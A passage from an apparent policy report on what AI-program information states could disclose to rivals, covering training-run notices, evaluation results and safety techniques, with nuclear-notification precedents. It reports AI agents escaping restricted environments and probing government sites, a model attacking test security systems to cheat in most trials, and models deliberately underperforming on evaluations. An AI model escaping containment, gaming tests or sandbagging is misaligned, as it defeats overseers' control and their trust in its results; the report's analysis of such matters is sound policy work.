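The national total is the best of the four to disclose because rivals have already estimated it and inspectors could check much of it. China has more reason to hesitate over disclosing it than the United States does. An honest Chinese total would have to include smuggled chips, and Washington could use it to judge how well US export controls were working.

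Figures for each site make the total easier to believe, because inspectors can choose a few sites and count the chips. The figure for a large campus may reveal little new. Epoch AI, for example, already projects that Huawei's campus at Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. But the state should not publish a complete list, because it would reveal sites that the rival had not found and help a saboteur identify the most important ones.

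The size of the largest training run would deserve a higher rating if anyone could verify it. Until then, a state that is racing could report a small run as easily as a state that is showing restraint. A round upper limit, such as "no run above 10²⁷ FLOP", gives nearly as much reassurance as the exact figure and makes the state's efficiency harder to calculate.

Publishing the compute used to train a named model is the worst trade-off. If the model is on sale, a rival can already test what it can do, so the figure mainly reveals how efficiently the state produced it. That information becomes less valuable as other developers catch up, which has usually taken about half a year. If the model is open-weight and its developer has said how much data it used, the compute is not a secret, because anyone can estimate it from the parameter count and the amount of data.

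## The timing of training runs

A compute total shows how much a program could do, but not what it is doing now. When an idle data centre starts up, a rival has to guess whether it is serving customers or training something dangerous. The state could remove the need to guess by giving notice before each large training run, stating the operator, the approximate size, the start window and the purpose. For example, it might announce that an American company will start a run of between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP in the first half of March, to improve a general-purpose model that it plans to sell.

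In the worked example, the calmer rival attacked after an unexpectedly high chip count raised its estimate of the chance that the program was racing from 10% to about 18%. Seeing several idle buildings start up in March could alarm it just as much. If the state had told it to expect a commercial run that month, it would expect the buildings to start up whether the program was racing or restrained, and its estimate would hardly move. But the rival has to believe the notice, and a racing state could easily call a dangerous run commercial.

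### The precedent of missile launches

Nuclear powers warn each other before they test long-range missiles, because a test can look like an attack in its first minutes. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of launches that would go beyond their own territory toward the other country. On 31 May 1988 they extended this to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, regardless of direction.

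Each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The notice stays valid for four days from that date, and a state need not send another message if it cancels the launch or postpones it within the four days. The messages go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communication posts in Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to set up in 1987.

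The agreement does not require a state to reveal the type of missile, what it carries, the reason for the test or how it went. Nor does it cover space rockets, cruise missiles or shorter-range ballistic missiles. For a launch from a submarine, a state need only name the sea, bay or quarter of an ocean, because submarines depend on staying hidden. It must give coordinates for the impact area, but it may make that area as large as it likes. The other side can therefore tell that the missile is not coming its way without learning where the submarine is.

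Other countries have made similar arrangements. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give at least three days' notice before a five-day window for testing ballistic missiles, and Russia and China signed a notification agreement in 2009. More than 140 states have subscribed to the voluntary Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, under which they are expected to give notice of missile and space launches and to report each year how many missiles they launched. China has not joined the code, but it warned Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The United States and Russia planned a much wider system in 2000, but it never came into operation.

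The 1988 agreement on launch notices has lasted well. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, but said it would keep sending launch notices. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine and, by its own account, warned Washington half an hour ahead, although the agreement did not require it. But notices do not always reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket, but the Russian radar crews did not get the message. They reported a possible attack, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Nobody can show that a launch notice ever prevented a war, but notices take so little effort that even a small benefit would justify them.

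### Where the comparison fails

If a state launched a missile without notice, its rival would know almost at once, because satellites can detect the hot exhaust. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the United States and Russia also tracked each other's test flights by radar. Training gives off no equivalent signal, because chips need power and cooling whatever they are computing. A rival may never find out that a notice was false, or that the state failed to send a required one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings would identify a training run if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it.

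However, a government that sees a busy data centre can spend weeks asking what it means, rather than the minutes it would have to interpret a missile. A state can therefore get some of the benefit of giving advance notice by answering such questions promptly.

Baker finds that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements all followed weaker ones. For example, the two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles. Unverified notices of training runs could be a similar first step. Both governments would have to agree on what counts as a run and get used to exchanging messages about runs, and later inspectors would need both the shared definition and the regular communication.

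### What counts as a run

AI development has no single, obvious moment like a missile launch. Microsoft AI (2026) describes three stages in making its model MAI-Thinking-1. Pretraining and then mid-training, which puts more weight on science, mathematics and code, gave the model broad knowledge. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason and respond. A developer can repeat reinforcement learning many times on the same model and release each result as an update.

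A rule that covered only pretraining would miss much of the training that comes later. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write for an industry newsletter, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so a single notice would have covered all of them. OpenAI has since published scores for how well its pretrained models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. One critic suspects that the pattern in these scores is an artefact of how they were measured.

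Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from testing, because in both cases the model attempts tasks and receives scores. In its timeline of its first security incident that summer, OpenAI wrote that "a new training run" began on 7 May. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wondered whether the company meant an evaluation, and concluded only from other details that it probably meant training.

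A workable definition of a training run would count all the training of one model, at any stage, including the compute used to generate and score the model's attempts. Notice would be due before the total passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and again before each further 10²⁶. Three successive updates of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore require a notice before the third. A laboratory that updated its model continually could not avoid giving notice by never finishing. The run would start when the developer first changed the weights and end when the developer stopped changing them or started using the model for other work. The state would report any interruption of more than a week.

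Other rules would depend on agreement about when a training run ends. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait between finishing a frontier model and using it to help make later models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### What a notice gives away

The dates of a training run would be useful to both thieves and saboteurs. A thief with one chance to copy a model's weights would wait until training was nearly finished, while a saboteur who meant to corrupt the data would act before it began. If the state in the earlier example announced that its 100,000 chips would start a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 March, a rival could work out that the weights would be most worth stealing around the end of May. If the state gave only a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the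 run could last anywhere from 29 to 290 days, and the rival would know much less about when it would end. Announcing a month-long window for the start, rather than a date, would make the end even harder to predict.

The reason for a delay can also be revealing. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model, partly to better protect its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. A spy could infer from this that the coming weeks were the best time to break in. But the new model's weights, the most valuable target, would not exist yet, so the postponement probably protected more than the announcement revealed.

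Commercial competitors would use the dates of training runs to guess when the next product was due. They could then time their own releases, or set up customer accounts in advance to distill the new model.

### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its AI agents broke out of their restricted environments. Its statements about the pauses are close to the kind of notice a state might give.

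OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the first pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its "latest models intended for deployment" for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It gave no dates or sizes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, so the two weeks had probably ended well before the announcement.

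On 1 September, OpenAI added in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra, its newest model, on hold for longer. It had restarted "the large frontier RL run" on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. In August the company had called its largest run "planned", but in September it said it had restarted a paused run. If these were the same run, readers could not tell whether it had begun before the summer.

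The second pause came later that month. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again in future (Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). The company said it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), but it disclosed this only on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

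| Event | Date | Disclosed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pause | Not given | 18 August | Probably weeks |
| Large run restarts | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days |
| Second pause begins | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days |
| Training resumes | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

For three weeks in October, twice as long as the pause itself, a foreign government that relied on OpenAI's statements would have thought training was still paused. If its spies had discovered the restart, it might well have taken OpenAI's silence for deceit.

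A foreign government could still learn some of OpenAI's plans from the news. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), on a Beijing news site, had reported by 29 September that OpenAI would abandon the affected run and start a new one with more safeguards. Beijing could also gather that OpenAI planned further versions of Astra and that the next big step was reinforcement learning. It could not have predicted the next release date very well. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. That was 81 days after the August restart and 47 days after the October one, and outsiders can't be sure which run, if either, produced it.

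Beijing learned nothing about the size, location or length of any run, or about what the chips did in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledged that the summer pause "did not halt all research". The August statement also concerned models intended for deployment, while a worried rival would care most about models the company meant to keep for internal use.

Outsiders could not check any of this either. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, but even they had not verified the repairs that the company reported. Foreign governments had no such access. OpenAI did tell the US administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

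The pauses were probably real, because OpenAI was admitting to embarrassing failures and expensive delays, and many employees would have known if it was lying. But a two-week pause at one company is weak evidence about a country's intentions, particularly as President Trump told reporters around the time of the second pause that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for a pause in AI research and development, partly to signal seriousness to China. The signal would work only if China could see the pause.

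### Which form of notice to give

Anthropic has already given something like an advance window. It disclosed an earlier training pause of several weeks only after it had happened, as Nolan (2026) reported in September. But on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and might delay it again if its safeguards were not ready. Outsiders then knew who would carry out the run, which stage of training it was and roughly when it was planned, but not how large it would be.

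A sceptical commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was using its chips for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It also reports that Anthropic had mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its share sale, and accepts that the company did move something because a false statement there carries legal risk. A government would not face that legal risk if it lied to a rival.

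States could choose among four forms of notice:

| Form | Reassurance | Leak | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact advance date | Low | High | Withhold |
| Advance window | Low; medium if the rival can check | Medium | Send to the rival in confidence |
| Notice at completion | Low | Medium | Give only to regulators |
| Yearly count | Low | Low | Publish |

Announcing the exact date of a training run reassures a rival hardly more than announcing a range of dates, and it is far more useful to a thief. A notice issued when the run ends is too late to explain the surge of activity, and it comes just when the new weights are most worth stealing. A yearly count of runs is safe because the dates are old by the time it is published, but it can't reassure a rival that is alarmed now.

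The advance window is the best of the four. The window should be about a month wide, and the notice should give a broad size band, the operator and the purpose, but not the location or expected end. The state should report a pause or restart within days, because a rival that still believes in a pause after it has ended is worse off than one that never heard of it. If Congress adopted Amodei's proposal that companies assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, the US government would have the facts for such notices before each run began.

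The window would deserve its medium rating only if the rival could check how the chips were being used. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can answer customers' questions but can't efficiently join a large training run. This might work less well against reinforcement learning, which spends much of its compute generating attempts, a step that needs less traffic between groups. Until governments have a reliable check, a window will mainly help a rival already inclined to believe the state.

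## Evaluation results

When a state announces a training run, a rival learns that a new model is on the way, but the rival mostly fears what the finished model will be able to do. An evaluation addresses that fear directly by testing what a model can do or how it behaves, and it produces a score or a yes-or-no finding. A state could disclose poor results on tests of dangerous abilities to reassure a rival, but a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. Honest results can therefore easily frighten a rival but will rarely calm it.

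### Five levels of detail

Suppose a laboratory tests whether its newest model can break into a well-defended computer network. From least to most detailed, its government could disclose:

- that the test took place
- whether the model crossed a threshold
- the score
- the tasks
- the transcripts of the model's attempts, and the methods testers used to draw out its best performance

A state reveals almost nothing by disclosing only that it tested a model. The disclosure also reassures other states very little, because a state racing for the lead would test its models too, if only to learn what they can do.

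A threshold finding shows a rival whether the model has crossed a given threshold. If the laboratory published the threshold beforehand, it can't change the threshold to suit the result. A finding that the model has not crossed it would reassure a rival who believed it, and would reveal nothing about how the laboratory built the model.

An evaluation score shows how far the model is from the threshold, and a series of scores shows how fast the program is progressing. Combined with the amount of compute used in training, a score also shows how efficient the developer's methods are.

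A rival that sees a score of 40% but not the tasks can't tell how good the score is, because it doesn't know how hard the test was. If the state also publishes the tasks, the rival can run the test on its own models and compare. But the rival's developers can also train for those tasks, after which the test is a much weaker measure of their models' ability. In some fields, publishing the tasks is itself dangerous. For example, a set of questions about making a pathogen would show which steps specialists consider the hardest.

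Transcripts and methods would show the rival whether the testers had really tried, which it has to know before it can trust a low score. They would also give it techniques for getting better performance from its own models. A transcript of a successful attack shows how to repeat the attack, and a developer can use the transcript to train another model.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI classifies dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could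 not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, and it gave no scores.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and this time the company described the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company assembled 20 newer ones in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra gained control much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. During this test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

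A Chinese official reading this announcement would conclude that an American company has a model that can break into well-protected systems, and that American intelligence agencies might get to use it without the public safeguards. A racing program is more likely than a restrained one to have such a model, so the announcement would raise the official's estimate of the danger even if it is entirely true, as the unexpectedly high chip count did in the worked example.

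OpenAI also published results meant to reassure. In tests where users tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these refusals restrain customers, and a foreign government worries more about the company and the US government. In other tests, models were given very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is good news for a government that fears an accident, but a government that fears the United States has reason to see a model that stays within its orders as a more dependable weapon.

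The announcement was still sensible. OpenAI released Astra two days later and restated the finding in its *Safety overview* (2026), so Beijing would soon have learned about the model anyway. A company that has admitted that one of its models crossed a threshold is also more believable when it later reports that another has not. The finding itself revealed little, but OpenAI could have announced it without saying what kinds of target Astra had defeated.

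### Two thresholds and a count of runs

In 2026, Anthropic judged that its model had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with novel ones. A rival government with its own scientists can already make the known weapons, so it would mainly learn from the CB-1 finding that terrorists could get help from such a model, which would endanger both countries. It would worry more about a model that reached CB-2, because existing defences might not work against a novel weapon.

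Together, the two findings place the model between two thresholds without revealing how close it is to either. This is a good compromise in a field where the details are dangerous. The findings also rest on the company's own judgement. A suspicious rival would assume that the model was just below CB-2 and that the next one might reach it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published scores from its tests. One test uses a simulated computer network, called a range, that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. In 2026 the reported result rose from 3 complete attacks in 10 runs to 6 in 10. A foreign analyst might conclude that AI had quickly become twice as good at such attacks.

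Ten runs are too few to support that conclusion. A result of 3 in 10 is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. If nothing had changed between the tests, a rise this large would still occur by chance 10% to 20% of the time. The rise may well be real, but its size is very uncertain. Readers can work this out only because the results include the number of runs, not just "30%" and "60%". The institute doesn't sell the models it tests, which makes it more credible than a developer, although Beijing might not fully trust a close ally of the United States.

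### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure from its R&D Automation Index that bears directly on the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear. *AI is now building AI*, by Raj, explains that the index rates the tasks in the company's AI research on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises.

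Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, and describes the index as a prototype.

A rise from 1% to 26% is nearly five doublings in six months. Continuing that trend makes a poor forecast, because a share can't keep doubling as it nears 100% and the easiest tasks probably went first. Leading a task under supervision is also well short of working alone. But military planners have to consider bad cases, and one is that the trend continues and Claude leads all of Anthropic's research by about the middle of November. The most reassuring part of the disclosure is that no work had reached AL5, but a rival can't check this without reading Anthropic's messages.

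In November, METR published an outside assessment of a closely related question, how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and thought that help from AI was much of the reason. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade.

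Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Foreign readers therefore saw an alarming conclusion but little of the evidence for it, and had to either trust METR or assume the worst.

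The redactions probably prevented a serious leak, but some useful information got through. METR said it could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. A competitor now knows to look instead at how the company uses AI in its own research.

### Why a low score proves so little

To reassure a rival, a state has to show what its models can't do. But a capable model may still do badly on a test because testers gave it too little time, no tools or unclear instructions, or left its safeguards on. A state racing its rival could do any of these things on purpose, or train the model to fail certain questions. A model might even underperform without anyone intending it, if its training happened to reward poor results on dangerous tasks.

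In the worked example, the rival began with a 20% estimate that the program was racing and would attack at anything above 15%. Suppose a restrained program would get a low score 90% of the time, and a racing program could arrange one 80% of the time. A low score would lower the rival's estimate only to about 18%, so it would still attack. If independent testers with full access cut the racing program's chance of a low score to 20%, the same result would lower the estimate to about 5%, and the rival would not attack.

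Those testers would need a version of the model without safeguards and would have to use their best methods. If the rival government supplied them, each government would learn something valuable from the other. Running the tests inside sealed hardware might prevent this exchange.

High scores can also mislead because a model may have seen the questions in training. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in their 2025 index adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with its tests. Companies reported many evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI tested Astra on newly disclosed flaws, but outsiders cannot repeat that test without the same 20 flaws and the same version of the model.

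A result also covers only the model tested. thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. A government could therefore publish accurate scores for every product its companies sell and still leave out the models its rivals most fear. A useful statement would be that, as of a given date, no model in any of the country's laboratories, released or not, had crossed the threshold.

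Evaluation results also depend on which version of a model is tested. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra reflect the access it gives to approved security specialists, while ordinary customers get a more restricted version. A Chinese laboratory testing the ordinary version could therefore get much lower scores even if OpenAI had reported its results honestly.

Tests also become too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now reach top scores within months on some evaluations that their designers expected to stay hard for years. One example is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later.

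A perfect score puts only a lower limit on a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and would have done so even if it had been far more capable. If a state wants to prove that its secret model is no better than one already on sale, a test on which both get perfect scores is useless. The state needs a harder test, and publishing the tasks will shorten the time before models get perfect scores on that one too.

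### Hundreds of proofs from an unreleased model

OpenAI faced the same problem in mathematics and expanded its evaluations to open research problems after its models had exhausted its existing tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after being given about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro.

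OpenAI did not name the model (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). It also did not publish the prompts or how much compute it used on each problem (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose all three (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*).

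Proofs are unusual among test results because readers can check them without knowing where they came from. OpenAI translated many of its proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

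A correct proof doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until the company released the model and others could replicate the results.

A rival government would learn that OpenAI, an American company, had a model, not yet on sale, that could solve research problems in many areas of mathematics. It could check some of the evidence itself, which makes the result hard to dismiss. None of this would reassure the rival, which might also wonder whether OpenAI had kept back anything useful for breaking codes. The leak was modest, since competitors learned that a model could solve such problems and roughly how much computing a success took, but very little about how to train one.

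### What gets left out

OpenAI had published a smaller set of results from an early version of Astra that summer, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten but did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. Solving ten out of ten would be astonishing, but if OpenAI had tried a thousand problems at $2,000 each, every solution really cost $200,000. The October release was better because it included the number of problems. There was about one family of results for every eleven problems, though OpenAI chose what was worth publishing and a family may answer more than one problem.

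Companies publish the results that will impress customers and investors. The same results alarm foreign governments, which have to guess at the failures. A state could therefore reassure its rivals a little by having its laboratories report how often their models fail. This would reveal little, provided the laboratories didn't explain what went wrong.

A rival also has to decide how to interpret a state's refusal to publish a result. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers should take a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality, an argument now known as unravelling. It assumes that the seller knows the quality of the goods and can prove it at no cost, and that the buyer knows this.

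Suppose each AI program has a danger score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. If no state published its score, a rival would assume the average, 50. Any state with a lower score would then publish it. The remaining silent states would have an average of 75, so those with scores below 75 would publish as well. This continues until only a state with a score of 100 has no reason to publish, so the rival should assume that any silent state has a score of 100.

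The conclusion changes if publishing does harm. Suppose proving a score leaks information, and the state considers that as bad as 20 points of extra suspicion. For a state with a score of 60, publishing is then as bad as a score of 80. Staying silent is equally bad, because the silent states have scores from 60 to 100 and the rival assumes their average, which is also 80. Every state above 60 therefore stays silent. If the harm is equal to 50 points, no state publishes, and the rival learns nothing from silence.

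Some states may also be unable to publish, perhaps because a company owns the result or nobody ran the test. If the rival thinks half of all states are in this position, it should assume a score of about 59 for a silent state. If it thinks only a tenth are, it should assume about 76.

AI developers have many honest reasons to withhold information, and McCandlish's explanation for the redactions is plausible. But a racing laboratory would offer the same explanation. A rival learns little from a refusal that both an innocent and a guilty state would make, as with Saddam Hussein's refusal to open his palaces.

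Unravelling should work best for facts a state can disclose without giving up much. A state has few good reasons to hide whether a model crossed a threshold, so silence about that is suspicious. Silence about testing methods means little, because a state has excellent reasons to keep them secret. Governments that want silence to be informative should therefore ask each other for threshold findings rather than testing methods.

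Regular publication also helps, because readers notice when a figure is missing. According to Raj, Anthropic plans to keep publishing its research measurements. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. A series of results is useful only if the test stays the same or the developer explains what changed. When OpenAI changed some of Astra's alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as intended, it added a note to the model's published safety report and put the new results in an appendix (OpenAI, 2026). A developer that quietly replaced a test after a bad result would be much harder to trust.

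### Testing together

Two rivals could test models jointly, so neither would have to rely on the other's word. Bucknall and colleagues judge this riskier than agreeing on shared protocols, partly because either side could use the testing methods to improve its own models.

A good numerical test of a dangerous ability also helps a developer that wants to create that ability, because it shows which changes work. In a joint exercise, each side may need privileged access to the other's models and testing systems, and could use that access to tamper with them.

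Writing a protocol doesn't require access to a model. The main drawback of protocols is that states and companies often try to shape international standards in their own favour, although Bucknall and colleagues think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

Bucknall and colleagues see much less danger in testing whether models produce false or biased content, or in jointly writing a set of test questions. They also think rivals could share evaluation software, such as the British institute's Inspect, without giving away the most sensitive methods. The planned exchange of testing practices between the United States and China could be fairly safe if it covers how to run and report a test but leaves out how to get the most dangerous behaviour from a model.

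### How much of a result to disclose

| Level of detail | Reassurance | Leak | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Low | Low | Publish |
| Whether the model crossed a threshold | Low; medium if a trusted outsider confirms it | Low | Publish on fixed dates, whatever the finding |
| Score | Low; medium if a trusted outsider confirms it | Medium | Publish without the compute |
| Tasks | Low | Medium; high for weapons | Publish only harmless or retired ones |
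| Transcripts and methods | Medium | High | Show only to an agreed examiner |

The threshold finding is the best of the five to publish because it tells rivals what they most want to know and reveals almost nothing else. The state should publish it even when it is alarming. If the state published only good news, rivals would soon assume that any silence meant a model had crossed the threshold. The state can reduce the alarm by telling rivals privately beforehand and by explaining who can use the model without its safeguards.

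Scores are most useful for models already on sale, because a rival can test those itself and check whether the state reports honestly. For an unreleased model, a score on a test that existing models have not already mastered can show that the program has not pulled far ahead, but only if the rival has reason to think the testers tried to get the model's best performance. The agreed examiner could provide that reason by reading the transcripts and reporting only whether the testers used a version without safeguards and gave it enough time and the right tools.

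## Safety practices and safety techniques

A finding that a model has crossed a threshold matters more if rivals know how the laboratory will respond, so a state might also describe its precautions. People use "safety information" for four things, which differ greatly in how much they reveal to rivals. A state may overlook these differences if it assumes that sharing safety information is harmless because nobody wants an accident.

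Suppose a laboratory makes four announcements. The first is a rule that it will stop training any model that can break into well-defended networks. A rival can't build anything with that rule. The second is an organisational practice that requires two senior officials to approve a restart. This is also harmless, unless the laboratory names the officials and so shows spies whom to bribe or blackmail. The third is a new technical method for correcting a model's behaviour during training. A rival could start using it the same week. The fourth describes the laboratory's security, and would greatly help a thief by revealing that the weights sit on machines in one building that only six engineers can reach.

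### Locks for nuclear weapons

The best precedent for sharing a safety technique with a rival is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States developed it because it worried about its own weapons, many of which it had placed with allied forces in Europe. American inspectors found allied aircraft ready to take off with working nuclear bombs. At one airfield the only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans for locks. He decided in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) to buy the locks for all nuclear weapons in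 NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

Some of the earliest locks had three-digit combinations, and later ones had four digits so that two people could each know half. Someone trying one combination every ten seconds could get through all thousand three-digit combinations in under three hours, so these locks mainly gave guards time to respond.

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, give two reasons it could do this. Both countries would clearly benefit from preventing an accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons, which stayed secret. Even now little is public about the locks' inner workings, which are worth protecting because more advanced versions disable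 the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass the lock.

The idea alone was much less useful to an enemy. A Soviet agent who knew about the locks would still have needed a weapon and its code. Soviet planners might have noticed that they could keep a weapon locked by stopping the code from arriving, but they already had plenty of reasons to attack American communications.

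It is hard to tell how much the disclosure changed. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union controlled its nuclear weapons centrally from the start. It stored the first ones as components, and releasing them apparently took a joint decision by political and military leaders. Devices similar to the American locks came "much later". *Are Suitcase Nukes on the Loose?*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that most Soviet tactical weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, eventually had safety systems against unauthorised use, usually electronic combination locks. Gennady Pavlov, who had 30 years' experience with Soviet nuclear systems, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that tactical weapons had fewer locks than strategic ones.

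Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to want locks. Another Los Angeles Times article that year explained that they liked centralised control because it kept the weapons in political hands. The American designs may have given them the idea sooner, but the evidence doesn't show that they did.

Moscow can't have learned much from the disclosure about the state of American weapons either, since a Soviet official who assumed that every American weapon in Europe was locked would have been wrong for over a decade. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no locks, and it took two more years to finish installing them.

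The main point was to make Soviet weapons less likely to go off without orders. The United States would gain from that even if Moscow feared American weapons as much as before. A state will overlook this benefit if it judges its disclosures only by how much they reassure others and how much sensitive information they give away.

Later nuclear safety work was harder to share because it required scientists to meet and work together. From 1994 to 1999, American and Chinese weapons scientists cooperated on storing and monitoring nuclear material. They kept to protocols and general techniques, avoiding specific designs. The exchange ended amid American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage, so a political scandal may end even careful cooperation.

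### When a safety method improves the product

Even the locks that made nuclear weapons safer had a military use. American commanders resisted the locks for years, but accepted them after seeing that locked weapons could be dispersed in a crisis without commanders losing control of them.

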